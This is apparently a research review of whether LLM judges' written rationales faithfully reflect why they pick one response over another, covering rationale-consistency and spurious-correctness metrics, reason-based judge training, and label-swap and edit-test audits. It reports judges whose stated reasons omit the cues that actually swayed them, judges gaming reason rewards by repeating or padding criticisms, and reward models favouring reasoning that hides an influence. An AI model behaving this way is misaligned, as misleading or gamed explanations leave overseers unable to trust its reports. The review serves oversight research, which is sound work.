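o3-mini's explanation listed strengths of B, including its emojis, its labels for the different versions, and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. The explanation gave no sign that o3-mini had checked the length of either response.

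The example also shows that the score depends heavily on the human list. The user did not say whether the limit was in characters or words, and A's four advertisements come to about 65 words. A judge that interpreted the limit as words would have had no reason to make the third point. The fourth point counts against B, so it cannot be a reason for choosing B. o3 still gets credit for it, so rationale consistency partly measures how thoroughly a judge reviews both responses.

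Wang and colleagues tested 19 models and found that the best scored only about 0.4. Despite similar accuracy, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3. Gemini 3 Flash likewise scored well below Gemini 3 Pro.

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without a comparable score for people. The reference list usually merges comments from several annotators, and one annotator might mention only half of the points. Scoring each annotator against the others would give a fairer target. The comparison also covers only problems, so a judge that preferred a response for its clear explanation would get no credit for saying so.

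The measurement seems stable. Replacing the grading model with DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the scores (R² = 0.983). The models also ranked similarly on 207 pairs of creative writing with reasons from different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for correct verdicts with wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, but nothing in the experiment suggests that o3-mini was hiding its real reasons.

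### Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, grade each rationale as a whole. A grading model reads a reference rationale, picks out the points that decided the comparison, and checks whether the judge named them. The judge passes or fails. The researchers then calculate:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose rationale fails / all correct verdicts

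They also report a fidelity score, which is the share of all verdicts that are correct and have a passing rationale.

They used these measures to compare two judges with almost the same accuracy. RRM-32B comes from the *Reward Reasoning Model* project, whose training rewarded only correct verdicts. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model.

| Dataset | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
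| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

They then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily with both judges. The trained model's average score on separate tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed with RRM-32B. Comparing the two judges' accuracy would not have predicted this collapse.

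Lai and colleagues conclude that high spurious correctness directly causes this kind of decline. Two judges are not enough to show that, since RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size and training. The policy may have exploited a weakness of RRM-32B that has little to do with its rationales.

Guessing cannot explain RRM-32B's spurious correctness of 59% on HelpSteer3. By the formula above, a judge with 74.7% accuracy that guessed whenever it had no valid reason would have a spurious correctness of 34%. RRM-32B may have relied on features that correlate with good responses but are not what the annotators cared about, written valid reasons that differed from the reference, or written reasons unrelated to how it chose. The score does not distinguish between these explanations.

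### One model in three roles

Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness on every dataset, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. It also wrote the reference rationales and graded the matches.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the annotators' comments into one rationale. The other two datasets contain only labels, so the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro which response had won and asked it to explain why that response was better. If it found no important difference, it was to justify the label by minor ones such as tone or formatting. On these two datasets, spurious correctness therefore measures agreement with Gemini 3 Pro's guesses about people's reasons, not with reasons people wrote.

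On PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro disagreed with the human label in 37% of pairs, so it was not especially good at predicting what people preferred. Yet when it agreed with the label, its reasons matched the reference 98.4% of the time. The most likely explanation is that it would give much the same reasons for a pair whether it was judging the responses or explaining a label it had been given.

Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's grading of 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales with that of human annotators and found good agreement (F1 = 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports using Gemini 3 Pro to grade other models, but it does not show that Gemini 3 Pro graded its own rationales fairly or that its reference rationales were right.

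The researchers accept that a pair may have several valid reasons, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models converge on the reference. Models from other companies also did well. GPT-5 with reasoning had a spurious correctness of 11.7% on HelpSteer3 and 6.9% on PPE-Preference, so Gemini 3 Pro's results are not due only to a match with its own style. But strong models' explanations may match because the models learned similar ways of explaining preferences, whether or not people had those reasons.

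The conflict of interest would be easy to reduce. One model could write the references, a model from another company could grade the matches, and the evaluator could leave both out of the ranking. For the datasets with only labels, the evaluator could collect a sample of new human explanations and check how often the generated references include the reasons people mention.

### Agreement and faithfulness

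An example in *R-Align* shows the main limit of these scores. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A sympathises and gives advice in a bulleted list, while B explains the physiology of anxiety and recommends more practice. The judge prefers A because its list is easier to scan. The reference judgement also favours A, but because it is more empathetic, so Lai and colleagues count the judge's verdict as spuriously correct.

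If the judge chose A because of the list, its rationale is faithful, though the reason is poor. A judge that chose A because of the list but praised A's empathy would have passed the comparison with human reasons. A developer who selected judges by this score would prefer the second judge, even though its rationale doesn't give the real reason.

The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs suggest that the reasons people give may not be the real causes of their choices either. A judge could therefore give all the same reasons as a person without describing what caused the person's label, let alone its own verdict.

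In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured agreement with people and faithfulness separately. Their models did classification tasks, not preference judgements. In one task, the model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and named the most important words. For a sentence about five children and another about ten, people had marked "five" and "ten" as important.

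The researchers compared the model's words with the human ones, then masked the model's words and checked whether its answer changed. They gave the model the correct answer for the first measurement and used its own answer for the second. These are the results after they had trained the models on the task:

| Model | Agreement with human words (random words: 26.5) | Answers changed by masking the model's words | Answers changed by masking random words | Answers changed by masking the human words |
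| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 35.3 | 16.3% | 27.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.0 | 22.3% | 28.3% | 51.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 44.3 | 33.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

The words that Mistral and Llama 3 named agreed with the human choices better than random words did, but masking the named words had less effect than masking random ones. An evaluator who checked only human agreement would have thought these explanations better than chance, even though the masking test suggests they were worse.

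Part of the difference may come from the models not always following instructions. They sometimes named too few words or words that were not in the text, which would have left fewer words to mask. Still, masking the human-chosen words changed about half of the answers in all three models. The models depended on words that people considered important, but two of them were poor at naming those words.

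### Training judges on reasons

All three 2026 papers also use reasons to train judges. Each method gives the full reward only when the verdict is correct and the judge's reasons match the reference well enough, so a judge that guesses the correct verdict but explains it poorly gets a smaller reward.

Wang and colleagues score the judge's reasons by average precision, and set the score to 0 if the verdict is wrong. Average precision depends on both which reasons match human points and where they come in the list. For each reason that matches, they calculate the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. They then add these shares and divide by the number of human points.

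Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge lists five. If the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match human ones, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.69. If its last three match, the score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36. The judge therefore scores higher when it lists the matching reasons first.

The Qwen researchers also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. This shows that a judge can get better at producing human-like reasons without basing its verdicts on them. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the verdict score removes the incentive for open contradictions, but does not ensure that the verdict follows from the reasons.

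Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales for this training too, but grading every training example with it would have cost too much, so they used GPT-OSS-120B instead.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a judge a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus if its main criticisms are similar enough to the human ones. The researchers had human comments for about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, they trained another model to predict the bonus, and they kept updating it as the judge's writing changed.

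Models grade critiques much more accurately when they have human comments to compare them with. The same team labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect by hand and asked models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched the team's 73% of the time without human comments and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those in the human comments. GPT-5-mini improved from 49% to 86%.

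In the next table, the verdict-only judges had the same training except for the reward for reasons:

| Judge and measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Wang and colleagues, rationale consistency on creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge, spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
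| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge, spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons less like human ones in three of these four comparisons. The Qwen team found that the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under this training. With the reward for reasons, such reasons almost disappeared. On creative writing, however, the reward raised rationale consistency only slightly above its starting level, so much of what the judge learned did not carry over to that kind of text.

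Accuracy improved as well. On JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, Wang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% with the reward for reasons and 70.0% without it. Their 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% with the reward and 75.7% without it.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, adding a reward for reasons to otherwise identical training raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average score over seven benchmarks by 1.9 percentage points, less than the 3.2 the paper reports. The paper gives averages of 64.8% with the reward and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores it prints for the judge trained with the reward average 63.4%.

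### Whether the judges learned more than wording

A judge rewarded for human-like reasons may learn only to write what annotators tend to write. For example, it could mention missing requirements and factual errors whenever it can, because annotators often do, while still choosing responses by their length.

Some evidence suggests that judges exploit this kind of reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that when the bonus depended on how many human criticisms a judge recovered, the judge learned to produce too many criticisms. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises unmatched criticisms. After long training, the judge began repeating the same criticism, and its reward for reasons rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then told the grading model to check for repetition.

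Average precision has a similar weakness. Extra reasons at the end of a list never lower the score, and they can raise it if they happen to match a human reason. Wang and colleagues did not limit the number of reasons during training, but their one-to-one matching prevents a repeated reason from earning credit twice.

In training, the judge is prompted to predict which response "will be more favored by human expert annotators" and then list its reasons. A judge that follows this instruction is explaining what the annotators would probably think. Its reasons could accurately predict the annotators' reasons without describing how it made its own prediction.

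The researchers mainly reply that the judges also became more useful. In the *R-Align* experiments, policies trained with the new judges averaged 59.7 across eight tests for the smaller judge and 61.7 for the larger one, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for policies trained with verdict-only judges. For each judge size, the policy trained with the new judge led on six of the eight tests. A policy trained with Wang and colleagues' judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. Its lead on difficult general prompts was small, at 21.2% to 19.1%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

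Lai and colleagues also report that the fidelity score predicts a policy's performance much better than accuracy does. The correlations appear to rest on seven judges, including RRM-32B. Recalculating them from the published averages without RRM-32B gives a less dramatic result:

| Dataset | Accuracy, all judges | Fidelity score, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
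| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still does better on all three datasets, but most of its advantage on HelpSteer3 comes from one judge. These correlations are also very uncertain because only six judges are left, all of them Qwen3 models or models trained from Qwen3.

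Together with the gains on JudgeBench, the results make it unlikely that the judges learned only to sound like annotators, since that alone would not be expected to make them pick objectively correct answers more often. The critiques also became more useful. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote answers using only a judge's criticisms. Its programs passed 87.2% of the time with criticisms from the new judge and 82.3% with those from the verdict-only judge.

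But none of this shows that the rationales are faithful. In the *R-Align* experiments, a policy's response earned +1 if the judge preferred it to a reference response and −1 otherwise. The rationale could affect the policy only through the verdict, so better policies are evidence of better verdicts. Human reasons carry more information than a label, and training on them may have taught the judge to notice more errors without making its rationale a true account of why it made a particular choice.

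The missing check is the edit test described earlier. An evaluator could collect pairs in which people prefer A because B contains an error, and prefer B once somebody corrects the error. Both the verdict-only judge and the judge trained on reasons would compare the original pairs, then the pairs with B corrected, and then pairs with B reworded but still wrong. Among the pairs where a judge first picked A, the results might be:

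| Measure | Verdict-only judge | Judge trained on reasons, if only its wording changed | Judge trained on reasons, if its verdicts also changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationales that cite B's error | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Verdicts that switch to B after the correction | 25% | 25% | 70% |
| Verdicts that switch to B after the rewording | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the middle column, the judge mentions errors far more often but depends on them no more than before. In the last column, the errors do affect its verdicts. The evaluator would then split the pairs by whether the rationale cited the error, to test whether the rationales show which verdicts depended on it. If correcting the error changed 70% of the verdicts in both groups, the training would have produced a better judge, but its rationales still would not show this.

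A further experiment could test whether the written reasons produce the gain in accuracy. The researchers could repeat the training with a judge that gives its verdict before its reasons, so that the reasons could not influence the verdict, and reward both as before. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from what the judge learned during training, not from writing good reasons before each decision.

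## Deciding how much weight a rationale can carry

How faithful a rationale has to be depends on how it will be used. If a rationale points out that answer B gives the wrong time for moonlight to reach Earth, a reader can look up the figure, and it doesn't matter whether the judge relied on that error. But if a developer reads 400 rationales, finds no mention of length and concludes that length had no effect, they are assuming that the rationales mention every important cause.

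### Auditing a judge by reading its reasons

A biased judge can pass this kind of audit, as Claude 3 Haiku would have done in the label-swap experiments. Reading more carefully would probably not help much. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced later steps, and compared their answers with counterfactual measurements. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where most people agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

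*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) discusses several studies of judges that explain their scores, and reports that none of them examined whether the explanations were faithful. Some assessed the explanations' coherence or stability, and others did not evaluate the explanations at all.

An auditor needs only a cue swap and a repeat run to find out whether a judge has a particular bias. Rationales are more useful beforehand, for suggesting what to test. For example, if a judge sometimes praises an answer for its headings, the auditor has a reason to test adding and removing headings.

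### Settling a disputed grade

Suppose the writer of answer A appeals against a verdict for answer B, and the explanation for the verdict is that B was more accurate. If B actually won because of its length, the writer may spend hours checking facts and then lose again.

Asking a second model whether the explanation is correct is unlikely to reveal the problem. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language-model judges each rated 2,800 explanations that 20 models had written for denied requests. They rated whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for truth. These truth ratings barely separated explanations with advice that would work from the rest (AUC 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5), and they tracked the explanations' fidelity no better. One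 judge reached an AUC of 0.97 on the question about the outcome, but the researchers needed an exact check of the outcomes to know they could trust it.

For a preference judgement, the equivalent check is to make the changes the rationale calls for and rerun the judge several times. If A still loses after its author has fixed every fault the rationale listed, the explanation was incomplete at best. This check is enough to show whether the author received usable reasons.

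An examiner can judge whether the verdict was right without knowing what caused it. It is safer to treat the rationale as a list of claims and check each one against the responses. "B is more accurate" gives the examiner very little to check, but "B also gives the correct time for moonlight" is specific enough that the examiner can see it is false, discard it and compare the answers again.

A second model may confirm a verdict because it has the same tendencies as the first. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three models agreed with each other on about 80% of comparisons but with people on only about 70%. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. A language model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners, who warned that the answers' "deceptive fluency" could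 mislead inexperienced lawyers.

People's preferences are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. When two responses are close, one person's disagreement with a judge is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, so several people should regrade the pair without seeing the original verdict.

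### Filtering preference data and training another judge

A developer might keep only the preference labels that come with good rationales. Suppose a judge produces 1,000 labels, 300 of which depended on length, and only 15 of those 300 have rationales that give length as a reason. Discarding those 15 removes faithful rationales and lowers the share of length-driven labels only from 30% to 29% (285 of 985).

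Using another model to score the rationales could make this worse. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether a model acting as a reward model would favour reasoning that omitted the influence of a cue. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and kept the cases where the cue changed the answer. For each question, they collected responses that described the cue's influence and responses that gave the same final answer without describing it. GPT-4o rated each response separately from 0 to 10 on how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that omitted the influence scored higher in 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the responses.

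GPT-4o may have been reacting to something other than the admission. A response that reaches one answer and then defers to a professor shows poor reasoning, which a rater could reasonably mark down. The responses that hid the cue also tended to be shorter, and always picking the shorter response would have favoured them in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the effect in training would be much the same whatever the cause, because the reward would favour reasoning that leaves out the cue.

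These results date from January 2025 and may not hold for current judges. A newer study, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), covers judges that assess answers about images. Its researchers kept the candidate answers fixed and varied only the explanations, so they could attribute changes in the verdicts to the explanations. The size of the effect varied across judges and datasets. The study supports the broader concern that plausible text sways judges, but it does not update the figures for hidden cues.

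To find out whether a filter improves the data, a developer can have people label a random sample of the kept and discarded pairs without seeing the rationales. The filter is worth using only if people agree with the kept labels more often than with the discarded ones. The developer should also check whether length predicts the judge's labels better than it predicts people's.

Training another judge on the rationales can pass on their omissions. Chua and Evans found that a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. If a model can learn from text to acknowledge influences, it can probably also learn to leave them out.

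The new judge therefore needs its own cue and edit tests, and should be compared with a judge trained on the same labels without rationales. The model that wrote the rationales should not assess the result. Chehbouni and colleagues describe research on *preference leakage*, in which a close relationship between the model that generated the training data and the judging model inflates evaluation scores.

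A safer use of rationales is to flag labels for human review. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) reports that, in text classification, explanations of correct and incorrect predictions differed in how well they matched the evidence, and that even a lightweight outside model could detect these differences. A developer could check the factual claims in each rationale and send the label to a person if any claim is false. This can work even if the claims had no effect on the verdicts.

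### Whether rationales help people catch errors

Human overseers often have to decide whether to accept a verdict that is shown with its rationale. An unfaithful rationale does the most damage when the verdict is wrong, because it gives the overseer a good-sounding reason to accept the error.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three evaluators rate answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written them. The evaluators tended to trust dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or did not work. One question asked about changes to a UNESCO charter that did not exist. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected. The evidence is qualitative, the evaluators were members of the research team, and they rated chatbot answers rather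 than judges' rationales.

People can also find an explanation useful when it hardly helps them. Participants in Gajcin and colleagues' study found the GloVE rules significantly more useful than the older method's rules, but they predicted the judge's decisions about equally well with either set.

Controlled studies of AI assistance show that explanations sometimes help people catch errors. None of the studies below involved preference judgements, but all report separate results for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, focusing on 280 that the researchers' fact-checking model was unsure about. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used visual puzzles and logic questions from the LSAT,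 the American law-school admission test.

| Task | What people saw | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Fact-checking | The AI's search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Fact-checking | The same, plus its reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
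| LSAT questions (Cohen and colleagues) | The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT questions | The answer and a model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | The answer and a model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | The answer and probabilities for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |

In the fact-checking study, adding the reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. But in a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, made people less accurate than having no assistance.

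The explanations worked much better for the LSAT questions, perhaps because the question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences in error-catching on the puzzles were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). In a separate experiment with 27 people, explanations of the puzzle answers raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

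In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not significant. The researchers did not test the two answers without explanations, so we don't know how much the explanations contributed.

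Before relying on rationales for oversight, a developer should give reviewers pairs of responses with known winners, show the judge's rationales to only half of the reviewers, and count how many of the judge's wrong verdicts each group accepts. If the reviewers who see rationales accept fewer, the rationales are useful for this purpose, even if they aren't faithful. A safer interface would show the judge's individual claims next to the relevant passages in both responses, and reveal the verdict only after the reviewer has chosen.

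### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a judge favours answers by experts, and whether its rationales would reveal this. For each of 400 pairs of responses, the judge writes its reasons and then scores both responses from 0 to 100. It does this in both orders, and the response with the higher average score wins. Averaging cancels a steady preference for one position, which some fairly recent judges still have. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time.

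The auditor runs the judge with an expert label on A, repeats that run with the same prompts, and then runs it with the label on B. The three runs take 2,400 calls in total.

| Comparison | Verdicts that change | Share of 400 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First run and repeat run | 24 | 6% |
| First run and swapped labels | 96 | 24% |

An auditor who skipped the repeat run would attribute all 96 changes to the label. About 24 of them would probably have happened anyway, which leaves about 72 for the label. (The rates are realistic. Chua and Evans found that answers changed 1% to 5% of the time without a cue, and usually 10% to 30% of the time with one.)

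To put an interval on the difference, let b be the number of pairs that change only when the labels swap, c the number that change only in the repeat run, and n the number of pairs:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If no pair changes in both comparisons, b is 96 and c is 24, so the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 13 to 23 points, or 52 to 92 pairs. The label clearly has an effect, but 72 pairs is only a rough estimate of its size.

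The direction of the changes provides a check. Suppose the verdict follows the expert label in 84 of the 96 pairs and goes against it in the other 12. Random changes should go in each direction about equally often, so about 12 of the 84 are probably random too. This again leaves about 72 changes that are probably not random.

The auditor then looks for acknowledgements. Each of the 96 pairs has four rationales, one for each order and arrangement of the labels, and the auditor counts a pair as acknowledged if any of the four gives the label as a reason. Suppose none does. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the probability of finding no acknowledgement in n pairs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound:

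p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Changed verdicts, none acknowledged | 95% upper bound on the acknowledgement rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 96 | 3.1% |

With no acknowledgements in 96 changed verdicts, the upper bound on the true acknowledgement rate is about 3%. But the label probably did not cause 24 of those changes, and for the other 72 the bound is about 4%. If a smaller audit found no acknowledgements in 30 changed verdicts, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

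The auditor should not count all 384 rationales as separate observations, because the four rationales for a pair are likely to resemble each other and so provide much less information than four independent ones. Counting them separately would lower the bound to 0.8%. The calculation also assumes that the search finds every acknowledgement. If the search finds only eight of ten acknowledgements that the auditor has planted as a check, the bound rises from 4% to 5%.

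### Adding an edit test

To test the reasons the rationales do give, the auditor picks 120 pairs in which the rationales from the first run credit the winner with a specific fact. They replace this fact with a neutral sentence of the same length, keep the labels the same, and run the judge again in both orders. The verdict changes in 42 pairs. Rewording the winner without removing the fact changes the verdict in 9. The verdict therefore depended on the fact in about 33 of the 120 pairs, or 28%.

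For the same 120 pairs, the auditor can combine this result with the label swap:

| | Verdict changes without the fact | Verdict stays the same without the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict changes when the labels swap | 18 | 12 |
| Verdict stays the same when the labels swap | 24 | 66 |

In 18 pairs, changing the fact and swapping the labels each reversed the verdict on their own, so the rationale gave a real reason but left out another. In 12 pairs, the rationale omitted a label that mattered, and there is no evidence that the reason it gave mattered. In 24 pairs, the stated reason mattered and the label swap revealed no omission. The remaining 66 pairs are hard to interpret, because the winner may have had so many advantages that losing one made no difference.

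Some pairs will be in the wrong group by chance. About 7 of the 30 verdicts that changed with the labels and 9 of the 42 that changed with the fact would probably have changed anyway. The auditor would need to rerun a pair several times in each condition before drawing a conclusion about its verdict.

The audit found that, for this version of the judge, with this prompt and pairs like these, swapping an expert label changed the verdict more often than a repeat run did, by 18 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 23). The rationales acknowledged the label in at most about 4% of the verdicts changed by the swap. Where they cited a specific fact, removing it changed roughly a quarter of the verdicts, after allowing for rewording.

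The audit does not support the conclusion that the judge decides on accuracy except when it favours expert labels. The auditor did not test any other cues, such as length or tone, and removing the cited fact left most verdicts in the edit test unchanged.

The developer can fix the known problem by removing author labels from the prompt, whether or not the judge's rationales mention them. The rationales can still supply claims to check, but their failure to mention other influences is almost no evidence that those influences are absent.

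### What to report

Other researchers need enough detail to repeat the audit and to judge how far its results apply. A report should state:

- The exact version of the judge, the date of the runs and the sampling settings, because results for one version may not hold for the next.
- The full prompt, including the exact wording of the request for reasons.
- Whether the judge wrote its verdict or its reasons first, and whether it could also reason privately.
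- Every cue the auditor tried, including those that had no effect. If an auditor tests 20 cues that do nothing, about one will appear significant at the 5% level by chance.
- How often verdicts changed in a repeat run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own outputs, argues that researchers should not treat the output of a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness.
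- The counts behind every percentage, with intervals. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) shows why. Several models appeared to agree fairly well with a legal expert about the quality of rationales, but the intervals showed that the agreement scores were unreliable, partly because the sample had only 30 documents.
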